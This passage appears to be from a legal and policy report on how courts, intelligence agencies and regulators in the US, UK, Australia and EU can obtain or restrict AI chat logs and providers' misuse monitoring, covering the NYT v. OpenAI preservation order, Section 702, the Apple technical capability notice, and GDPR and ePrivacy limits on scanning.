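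OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. In the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded the parties' agreement. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to more than 80 web domains that the newspapers had named, wherever the users were.

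The newspapers also asked to read some of the logs, first 1.4 billion conversations and later a random sample of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business customers. The sampled chats were thus older than the preservation order. OpenAI still had them because it keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

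OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only conversations relevant to the newspapers' claims. On 7 November 2025, Judge Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given that it had removed identifying details and a protective order restricted who could see the chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Judge Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. In March, Judge Wang ordered the production of another 88 million logs that predated OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected works, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

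These safeguards reduce the risk to users but do not remove it, because a conversation that mentions an illness, an employer and a small town can identify someone even after software has deleted the name. The civil case also affected far more people than the criminal warrant. Investigators had to show probable cause to identify one suspect, while the newspapers obtained 20 million conversations because a judge considered them relevant to a copyright dispute.

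### Secret demands for intelligence

A national security letter lets the FBI demand limited information about a user's identity without a judge's approval. The FBI cannot use the letter to get prompts or answers. It can forbid the company to mention the letter, though the company can challenge that ban in court.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies target non-Americans outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence must first submit their procedures for choosing targets and handling data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. If the court approves them, the government can direct companies to help for up to a year without a separate court order for each target. Targets don't have to be suspected of a crime. A claims handler in Madrid, for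 example, could be a target if an agency expected their account with an AI provider to contain foreign intelligence.

A chatbot provider probably qualified as a covered company even before Congress widened the definition in April 2024, because the definition already included remote computing services. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118-27* (2024) added "any other service provider" with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. ZwillGen, a law firm, objected that this wording dropped the requirement that the company provide a communication service. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, warned that almost every American business would fit the new definition.

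Supporters said they would use the new wording narrowly. A statement in the Congressional Record (2024) says it is aimed at one type of technology company that the secret court had found to be outside the old definition, and calls the number of such companies "extremely small". The text is much broader than this stated intent. An AI company would find it hard to argue that it was exempt, and the wording could cover a data-centre operator that stores customer-held records.

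Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. Until then, a company that ignores a valid directive risks contempt of court. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

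In November 2026, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew the programme before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics, who have long sought a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms.

### How often governments ask

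The table shows the requests each company reports. The figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the late 2024 and late 2025 editions of its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
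| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content almost doubled in the latest half-year, and requests for account details nearly tripled. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but to only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed content in both of its cases, covering eight accounts, and received seven requests to preserve data. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, listed no later report on government requests.

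These numbers are small for services with hundreds of millions of users, but they leave out much of the access to chat logs. The companies report national security demands only in broad bands, which were 0 to 249 for OpenAI in late 2025 and 0 to 99 for Anthropic in all of 2024. Demands to Microsoft, Amazon or a business customer do not count towards the AI company's total, and Anthropic's practice of redirecting agencies to customers lowers its figure further. Police can also find chats on a suspect's phone without contacting the provider. In the civil case, a single order covered 20 million conversations.

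### What providers must report

Providers also send information to the authorities without a demand. Federal law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. Providers must report once they learn of the material, but the law does not require them to search for it. This limit exists because of the Fourth Amendment, which does not generally apply to a private company's searches. If the government ordered the searches, the company might count as its agent, and defendants could challenge the evidence.

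OpenAI searches for child sexual abuse images anyway, using a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). If a scan finds an apparent abuse image, OpenAI must report it, even if it came from a zero-data-retention (ZDR) customer.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic made 15,079, of which 12,614 came from software that compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images and 2,018 from a classifier for new images. For child sexual exploitation, providers' own monitoring gives the authorities much more information than government demands do.

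Federal law has no similar reporting duty for planned violence. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose content if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) covers a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Police found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

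The Tumbler Ridge shooting prompted a debate in Canada about whether companies should have this discretion. A legal duty to report might have changed OpenAI's decision not to tell the police about the suspect's account, depending on the threshold. A duty to report only credible and imminent plans would have matched the test OpenAI used when it made that decision. A lower threshold would probably have covered the account, but police would also have received the conversations of people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

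A reporting duty can also discourage monitoring. If a company is liable only for threats it knows about, it can reduce its liability by reviewing fewer conversations. A legislature could respond by requiring monitoring, but companies would then have to search private conversations, including those of customers who chose zero data retention (ZDR).

### How much risk safety logs add

Pfefferkorn summarises the case against keeping logs as "if you keep it, they will come". A government will eventually ask for any user data that a company stores in readable form, and requests increase once investigators learn what the company can supply. A log created to catch hackers can help identify protesters, because the provider's reason for keeping it does not limit what a court may order.

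Providers reply that they can limit this exposure by deleting logs quickly, storing them separately and letting few employees read them. Quick deletion helps most, because a provider usually has nothing to produce if a warrant arrives after the logs are deleted. But police can require a provider to preserve an account's records, and the court order in the New York Times lawsuit suspended deletion for most of OpenAI's users for more than four months.

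Separate storage and narrow access protect users mainly from hackers, curious employees and commercial use. They give little protection against a court, which can order the company to have its authorised employees retrieve the data. OpenAI stored the chats it preserved for the newspapers in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and said it would use them only to meet legal obligations. Those obligations would include a criminal warrant for the same chats.

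The risk added by a safety log depends on what else the provider keeps. A consumer who saves years of conversations in ChatGPT already has a readable archive on OpenAI's servers, so a 30-day safety log adds little. For a law firm or hospital that would otherwise have zero data retention, the log may be the only copy of the customer's prompts that the provider holds. The objection to mandatory retention is much stronger for these customers than for the general public.

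Encryption with keys that only the customer holds shifts demands for chat logs to the customer, which may be better placed to contest them. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it planned this kind of encryption for ChatGPT, along with automated systems to detect safety problems. It also plans to let those systems send serious cases to human reviewers, which would leave some readable records.

### When a foreign law forbids disclosure

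In 2016, Microsoft persuaded a federal appeals court that an American warrant did not reach emails stored in Ireland. Congress ended that argument in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a company covered by the Stored Communications Act to produce data in its possession, custody or control wherever the server is. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and its policy directs foreign police to use official channels with Ireland. An American court could still order the parent company to produce those users' records if the parent controlled them.

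The CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for content. To do so, the provider must reasonably believe that the user is not American and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a data-access agreement with the United States and gives providers a similar right to object. The United States signed the first of these agreements with Britain in 2019 and Australia in 2021. These agreements also let each country's police send orders directly to providers in the other, though the partner country may not target Americans.

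A provider facing a conflict with any other country's law can still ask an American court to apply comity, the practice of giving weight to another state's laws and interests. The leading case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987). Victims of a plane crash in Iowa had sued two French manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that France's blocking law forbade disclosure and that the plaintiffs should use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking law did not remove an American court's power to order disclosure.

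The court told judges to weigh how important the documents are to the case, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, and whether the requesting party can get it another way. They must also compare the harm to American interests if the company refuses with the harm to the foreign state's interests if it complies. Lower courts often also consider the hardship to the company and its good faith.

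Suppose federal prosecutors want prompts from the insurer in Madrid. A request for one employee's prompts from one week would be specific, unlike a request for the whole company's logs. The prompts' origin in Spain favours the insurer, and prosecutors may be able to obtain them through a treaty request to Spain instead. But if the prompts concern a planned attack on an American hospital and the treaty request would take months, a judge is likely to order disclosure. The judge would weigh the same factors if disclosure conflicted with Article 48 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts compliance with foreign orders, or with Chinese laws that require official approval before data goes to a foreign court.

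Courts give a foreign law more weight if the company can show a real danger of punishment under it. American courts have often ordered disclosure despite the French blocking law, partly because France has seldom prosecuted anyone under it. The Canadian judge in the OVHcloud case reasoned similarly.

OpenAI obeyed the preservation order in the New York Times case without waiting for a ruling on European law. When asked whether the order violated European privacy rules, OpenAI said it was complying "because we must follow the law", while it challenged the demand in court. It kept European users' deleted chats for more than four months, until the newspapers agreed that it could stop.

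## The British order to Apple and secret demands to change a product

The American demands described so far mostly concern records that a company already holds. The British government can also order a company to build or maintain the technical ability to produce readable data, and the company must keep the order secret. Apple received such an order, called a technical capability notice, over its encrypted iCloud storage. Although the case concerned cloud backups, it matters to AI providers because some now let customers hold the encryption keys to monitoring data, and an order to change the system might bypass that protection.

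### What a notice can require

The power comes from Part 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Home Secretary may give a notice to a telecommunications operator if the notice is necessary to ensure that the operator can help with warrants and its demands are proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision. The commissioner reviews the Home Secretary's reasoning by the standards of judicial review rather than deciding the matter afresh. If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the chief commissioner to decide instead.

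Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the cost, the number of users and whether the company can technically comply. A notice normally lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it with a commissioner's approval.

*The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) points out that a notice does not itself authorise surveillance. The police or an intelligence agency still needs a warrant or another authorisation to obtain anyone's data, and the notice ensures that the company is able to comply. Suppose a warrant covers a suspect's online backup. If the company has the key, it can unlock the backup, but if only the suspect has the key, the company can hand over only scrambled data.

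The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows notices that oblige a company to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of" that company. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* limit this duty to cases where removal is "reasonably practicable". They also exempt companies that serve no more than 10,000 people from some obligations.

The Home Secretary can give a notice to a company outside Britain and require it to act outside Britain. British courts can enforce such a notice against a company abroad only if it relates to interception warrants or to data about communications, such as who used a service and when. They cannot enforce one that relates only to warrants for government hacking. A company that receives a notice, and anyone who works for it, must have the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

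Parliament strengthened these powers in 2024. The Home Secretary can now order a company that has already helped with a warrant or similar demand to report certain planned product changes in advance. This order is also secret, and the Act does not require a commissioner to approve it. The order gives the Home Secretary time to issue a technical capability notice before the company makes the change, but not the power to veto the change.

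Under another 2024 amendment, a company that asks the Home Secretary to review a notice doesn't have to comply with the disputed part during the review, but it may not change the affected service in ways that would reduce its ability to help the authorities. It therefore cannot respond to a notice by quickly introducing stronger encryption. Before deciding, the Home Secretary must consult a panel of technical advisers and a Judicial Commissioner, and the chief commissioner must approve a decision to keep or vary the notice.

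### The order to Apple

Apple normally holds the keys to its users' iCloud backups and can unlock the backups for the police. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys for backups, photos and most other iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read that data.

On 7 February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January. According to the summary of the article in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the notice demanded a general ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and repeated that it had never built a "backdoor or master key". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*,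 suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. But withdrawing it in Britain could not satisfy an order that also covered users elsewhere.

Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to conceal even that a hearing was taking place. The two judges, Singh and Johnson, wrote that this would have been "a truly extraordinary step". On 7 April 2025, they ruled that the public could know who had brought the case and what it was about. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, had meanwhile brought their own claim.

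The American government objected too. President Trump said the British demand was "something that you hear about with China". Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, warned that a backdoor into Americans' encrypted data would violate their privacy and expose the data to hostile hackers. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

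According to the judges in Apple's second case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a new order in September. Privacy International said the new order was believed to cover only Britain, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), an article on a community news site. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the order, or substantially changed it, under American pressure. Apple brought its second claim in July 2026.

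The government still refused to confirm that any notice existed. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator upheld that refusal under freedom of information law (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Yet two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden the company to discuss the matter further with Congress.

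On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. A Home Office witness had said that ministers and officials "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). But the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief newspapers about it. They concluded that official confirmation would not damage national security, because anyone who followed the subject already knew about the notice. Keenan and Basri say this was the first time a court had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

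The contents of the notice remain secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Users who already have it on will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though Apple had set no deadline by the day of the ruling.

### Why customer-held keys may not be enough

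No technical capability notice to an AI provider has become public. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a provider that received one would have to keep it secret.

When customers hold the encryption keys to their monitoring records, a provider may have nothing readable to give a court. An order to change the system is harder to resist, because the AI provider or its cloud partner has to process readable text to answer each request. Apple, by contrast, can store a backup for years without reading it.

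Suppose a London insurer holds the only key to its monitoring records, and the police have a warrant for one employee's prompts. Under a notice, the provider might have to copy that employee's prompts as they reach the model, before they are encrypted for storage. The insurer's key would still protect the stored copy, and its log of key use would show nothing unusual because nobody had used the key. If the provider instead altered the software that checks the stored records for misuse, the log would show that the key had been used, but that use might look like an ordinary check.

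Remote attestation of the provider's software could reveal the change, but only if the customer required it for both the servers that run the model and those that do the monitoring. A routine update could also add a copying function, and a provider under a notice could not explain what the update did. The provider might have to choose between misleading the customer, breaking the secrecy rule and withdrawing the service.

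The 2024 amendments could also affect a provider that has not yet adopted customer-held keys. Moving British customers' logs out of its own storage would make the provider less able to comply with warrants. If it had helped with an earlier warrant, the Home Secretary might be able to order it to report the move in advance. If it had asked for a review of a notice covering those logs, it probably could not move them until the review ended.

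### Whether the Act covers AI providers

The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly, without mentioning AI. The definition covers anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in Britain, wherever the company is. Such a service can consist of helping people create, manage or store communications that may travel over a network. A communication can be data "of any description" and can pass between a person and a thing.

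A company that hosts a chatbot seems to count as an operator under the Act. The user sends a prompt over the internet, and the service produces an answer and often stores the conversation. The company could object that its computers exist to generate answers, while the Act defines a telecommunication system as one that exists to transmit communications. But the Act lets a company count as an operator even if the network belongs to someone else, so the internet itself can be the system. A court would probably treat a service such as ChatGPT as covered, especially if it saves conversations.

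The argument is weaker for a company that publishes a model's weights and lets others run them, because it provides no continuing service and never receives the prompts. A company that sells access to its model through a cloud company has less protection. Since 2024, the definition of an operator has included anyone who controls a system abroad that another company uses to provide a telecommunications service in Britain. If a British bank's chatbot depends on a provider's servers in Virginia, the provider could be an operator even though the bank deals with the users.

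The Act's encryption clause covers only protection applied "by or on behalf of" the operator. If a customer encrypts its logs with its own software, the clause probably does not apply to the AI provider. But under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's system encrypts the record before writing it to the customer's storage, so OpenAI has arguably applied the encryption even if the customer owns the key.

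The order to Apple fits this broader reading, since Apple's software encrypts the data but only the user has the keys. The order does not prove the reading correct, because its contents are secret and its lawfulness is undecided. A provider could also argue that it cannot practicably remove encryption without the customer's key. That argument would work better against a demand to decrypt old records than against a demand to redesign the system for new records.

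Even if the clause does not cover customer-applied encryption, the Act separately allows obligations to provide facilities or services and obligations about handling information. These might cover copying a prompt before encryption, if the regulations included a suitable duty. A notice could also go to the cloud company that runs the model or manages the customer's keys.

### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

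Australia has had its own technical capability notices since 2018, under the Telecommunications Act 1997. The attorney-general issues them with the approval of the communications minister. The law applies to any company that provides an electronic service to users in Australia, so an AI provider would find it much harder to argue that it was exempt.

Australian law expressly forbids a notice that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, including any new ability to decrypt the protected data. Britain's Act has no such ban and relies on proportionality and practicability instead. It would therefore be very hard to use an Australian notice to obtain the general power to unlock Advanced Data Protection that The Washington Post described.

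The ban does not rule out narrower changes. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness aimed only at technology connected with a particular person, as long as it does not endanger other people's data. The Australian government could argue that copying one employee's prompts before encryption does not weaken any encryption. The provider might reply that it had to install the copying function on servers that every customer uses, so an attacker who gained control of it would put all customers at risk.

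### Public safety and the risk to other users

The British government argues that encryption should not put terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals beyond the reach of the law. In a statement quoted by Martin, a spokesperson compared the power to a judge's authority to permit a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car. The spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

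The comparison with a house search supports the use of warrants, but it does not settle whether a company should redesign a product for everyone to comply with them, because police can search one house without holding a key to every other. A technical capability notice can also support bulk interception warrants, which need not name a suspect. Liberty and Privacy International warned that political dissidents and religious and LGBT+ communities would be particularly at risk, according to their law firm, Leigh Day.

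Judicial approval is a real safeguard because the Home Secretary must convince an independent judge that a notice is necessary and proportionate. But the commissioner works in secret, and the affected users cannot argue their side. The tribunal's finding about the press briefings contradicted the Home Office's evidence, which is a reason for caution. Outsiders could check that evidence against published newspaper articles, but they cannot check what the Home Office tells a commissioner.

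The government has a weaker case for making AI providers redesign products for business customers than it had for making Apple redesign iCloud. The holder of an iCloud key may be the suspect, who is unlikely to unlock the evidence. But the police can usually get an insurer's monitoring records by serving a warrant on the insurer, without involving the AI provider. They would have a stronger reason to approach the provider if the insurer were under suspicion or outside the British courts' reach.

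Apple has asked the tribunal to decide whether the Act allows the government to regulate the security and privacy services that a company offers. If the tribunal rules that the Act does not, AI providers will have a strong argument for keeping customer-held keys available in Britain. If it rules that the Act does, a provider that receives a similar notice may have to build the required access or, like Apple, stop offering the protection to British customers.

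## European Union law: limits on scanning and duties to monitor

In December 2020, a privacy rule written for telephone companies began to apply to messaging apps in the European Union. Facebook stopped some of its scanning of private messages for child abuse material, and reports linked to the EU fell by about half within weeks. EU law also pushes companies to monitor their products more closely, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine AI providers that fail to track serious incidents involving their most capable models.

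### The fall in abuse reports

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. Nobody except the users may listen to, store or otherwise monitor a message without their consent, unless a law authorises it. On 21 December 2020, a new definition in telecoms law extended the directive to messaging, internet calls and web-based email, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026). The directive made no exception for companies that voluntarily looked for child abuse material.

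Companies interpreted the change differently. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo publicly committed to keep scanning. Facebook switched off some of its detection tools for messaging services in Europe, saying the directive left it no choice, according to the BBC's *Facebook child abuse detection hit by new EU rules*.

NCMEC (2022), the American centre that receives these reports, published the original figures. EU-related reports fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18. NCMEC also published annual totals.

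| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports made available to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in the EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

If the EU had kept its 2020 share of reports worldwide, its countries would have received about 1.4 million in 2021, well over twice the actual number.

Christmas and New Year may explain part of the 46% fall in the weekly figures, which compares the three weeks after 21 December with the three weeks before (Missing Children Europe and Eurochild, 2021). Holidays cannot easily explain a 58% fall over 18 weeks, but NCMEC accepts that other factors may have contributed.

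The law's effect is also hard to separate from one company's interpretation of it. Facebook made the great majority of the world's reports at the time, so its decision to stop scanning could lower the total by itself. A temporary exemption took effect on 2 August 2021, but NCMEC's *Briefly* notes that the decline continued through the year, probably because Facebook had still not resumed scanning in October, as ECPAT complained in *When will Facebook resume its measures* (2021).

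The number of reports also does not equal the number of children or crimes involved. Swiss police said that just under a tenth of the roughly 9,000 reports they received in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC examined the images in its 2020 reports to Switzerland and said that at least 63% of the image-based referrals showed graphic abuse. The 2020–21 figures are therefore good evidence that detection fell, but much weaker evidence of how many children lost protection.

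### The exemption and its lapse in 2026

The EU's interim ePrivacy exemption let messaging companies scan for child sexual abuse under certain conditions while the EU negotiated a permanent law. The EU extended it once, to 3 April 2026, and the Commission proposed a second extension to 2028. National governments agreed, but the European Parliament wanted a narrower exemption ending in August 2027, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026). The talks failed in March and the exemption lapsed.

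This time, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would keep scanning, as Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation* reported. Germany's federal police had warned that reports would drop drastically, but they still received more than 10,000 a month afterwards, slightly fewer than before. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the police could see no concrete link between the decrease and the lapse. Only slightly more than half of the reports were criminally relevant.

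Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped some scanning in 2020 but continued scanning in 2026 under much the same confidentiality rule. The effect of a legal limit on monitoring evidently depends partly on how much risk each company will accept. The companies that continued relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. EU legislators disagree with at least part of that reasoning. They state in the preamble to the 2026 regulation that, without a national law or an exemption, providers can no longer rely on general data protection law for this scanning.

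The regulation restores the exemption until 3 April 2028. Parliament voted for its amended version on 9 July, and the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026) records national governments' approval on 23 July. The regulation excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. A person must confirm any newly detected material before the company reports it, and the company must delete data about a suspected case within 12 months.

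This exemption covers only child sexual abuse, so an AI provider could not use it to look for cyberattacks or weapons work. It also requires that text-scanning software be unable to "deduce the substance of the content". A classifier built from a language model works by interpreting what the user wrote, so it would have difficulty meeting that condition even when used to look for child sexual abuse.

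### Whether a chatbot conversation is a protected communication

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not decided whether the ePrivacy Directive covers conversations with chatbots. If it does, a provider could monitor them for most kinds of misuse only with the user's consent or under a law that specifically allows it.

The argument that the directive covers chatbot conversations starts with its definition of a communication as information "exchanged or conveyed between a finite number of parties", which does not say that every party must be human. *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe* (2025) describes the protection as rather broad. The preamble to the 2018 telecoms code adds that messages involving a company can count if there is a natural person on at least one side, as there is when someone uses OpenAI's ChatGPT. People also confide in chatbots much as they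 would in a letter.

However, the directive protects communications sent through a communications service. The code defines an interpersonal communications service as one that enables a direct exchange between persons who choose the recipients, and a model is not a person in law. The code's preamble also excludes websites and exchanges between machines.

A further objection is that the chatbot provider is a party to the conversation, which is also how Christakis (2026) describes it in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*. When someone emails a bank, the email company carries the message and must keep it confidential, but the bank may read it because the bank is the recipient. A chatbot provider is in the bank's position. The point about companies in the code's preamble brings the email service within the rules, but it does not make the bank an email service.

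EU regulators have put ChatGPT in a different category, that of very large online search engines. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act's strictest rules for search engines. The designation is only indirect evidence, because one product can combine search with other functions.

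An ordinary conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside the directive. Conversations probably fall within it if people use the product to talk to one another, for example in a group chat that includes a model. A small chat feature might still fall outside the directive, since Arthur Cox's *Changes for over the top communications services* explains that the code excludes messaging that is a "minor ancillary feature" of another service, such as chat in an online game. A chatbot inside a messaging app is harder to classify, because when someone writes to Meta AI in WhatsApp, Meta both carries the message and answers it.

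If covered, an AI provider would need consent from fewer people than Facebook did, because a chatbot conversation usually has one human user and a private message has at least two. But consent must be freely given and users can withdraw it, so a provider could not depend on it to monitor an attacker.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the ePrivacy Directive does, as long as the records relate to an identifiable person. The provider needs one of six legal bases for using such data, and for misuse monitoring it will usually rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, it must have a genuine interest, the monitoring must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

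Protecting a service from fraud and attack is plainly a legitimate interest, but gathering evidence for the police is much less likely to be one. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent or prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. A legal duty could justify such sharing, and a threat to someone's life might provide a separate basis. A provider should therefore justify its routine monitoring by the need to stop misuse of its own product, and assess each referral to the police separately.

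Under the same judgment, a useful measure is not necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively by less intrusive means. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and Private Safety Processing (PSP), the newer systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore weaken the legal case for the older arrangements. If Anthropic can search for stolen credentials in records that one bank keeps in its own cloud account, a regulator can ask why Anthropic must hold another bank's prompts itself. Anthropic could reply that customer-held records are less effective when the customer is the one misusing the model, which is a good argument for holding an unknown start-up's prompts but a poor one for holding a supervised bank's.

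The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but the provider must be able to justify the one it chooses. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the published policies and interfaces of five consumer chatbots. He found that a provider may keep a human-reviewed conversation for up to three years after the user deletes it, and that safety scores may be kept for seven years. The 12-month limit for suspected child abuse in private messages does not bind chatbot providers, but it is a natural comparison for regulators. A provider could argue that a score reveals far less than a conversation and helps it recognise repeat offenders, but this argument is weaker if the score carries a label such as "self-harm".

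Users must also be able to find out what happens to their data. According to Christakis, all five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Google's Gemini warned users of this in the interface.

Sensitive data is the hardest case. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and certain other subjects unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Suppose the hospital in Lyon sends a patient's notes to a model and the provider keeps them for 30 days to look for attackers. One exception lets the hospital use the notes for treatment, but it does not obviously cover the provider's security checks. Getting explicit consent from every patient is impractical. The provider might rely on the exception for substantial public interest, but only if EU or national law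 supports that use.

The provider also cannot avoid the problem by saying that most prompts contain nothing sensitive, because the court held in the Meta case that the prohibition applies to data collected as a block if the block includes even one sensitive item. A provider's best reply comes from an earlier case about Google, *GC and Others* (2019), in which the court accepted that a search engine cannot check every page in advance and applied the prohibition within the limits of the search engine's responsibilities and capabilities. But Google was indexing pages that others had published, whereas an AI provider chooses to keep its customers' confidential text. A hospital's demand for zero data retention therefore has a firm basis in the GDPR.

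Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Blocking one answer will rarely have such an effect, but closing an account that a freelance programmer needs for work could. Adding a human reviewer does not always take the decision outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated an automated credit score as a decision in itself because lenders relied on it so heavily. A ban might likewise count as automated if the reviewer approves hundreds an hour based on a classifier's score. Where the GDPR allows automated decisions under a contract, the user must be able to contest them and obtain a human review.

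### Who is responsible for monitoring a customer's traffic

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the insurer in Madrid asks a model to summarise a medical report, the insurer is the controller and the AI provider is normally its processor.

If the provider decides to keep prompts, search them for attackers and close accounts under its own rules, it is pursuing its own purpose, so the GDPR treats it as a controller for that activity, even if the contract lists it as a processor. The provider then needs its own legal basis and must normally ensure that the people concerned are informed. The insurer also needs a justification, because it is giving its clients' data to another company for that company's purposes.

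A provider may object that it monitors on the customer's behalf, since every customer benefits from a secure service. That is true of checks the customer has requested and can direct, such as a search for the customer's stolen access keys. It is not true of checks on whether the customer is building a weapon, because no customer would instruct a provider to investigate the customer itself for that.

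EFS fits the processor role comparatively well if Anthropic's software only sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Under PSP, OpenAI receives a risk signal that lets it act against a dishonest customer. Receiving that signal probably makes OpenAI a controller for at least the signal itself, which gives it more legal responsibility, though a short label is much easier to justify than a store of conversations.

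### Foreign demands for European data

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a court judgment or agency demand from outside the EU can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. An American warrant served directly on a provider under the CLOUD Act does not by itself meet that condition. Article 48 applies "without prejudice to" the regulation's other grounds for sending data abroad.

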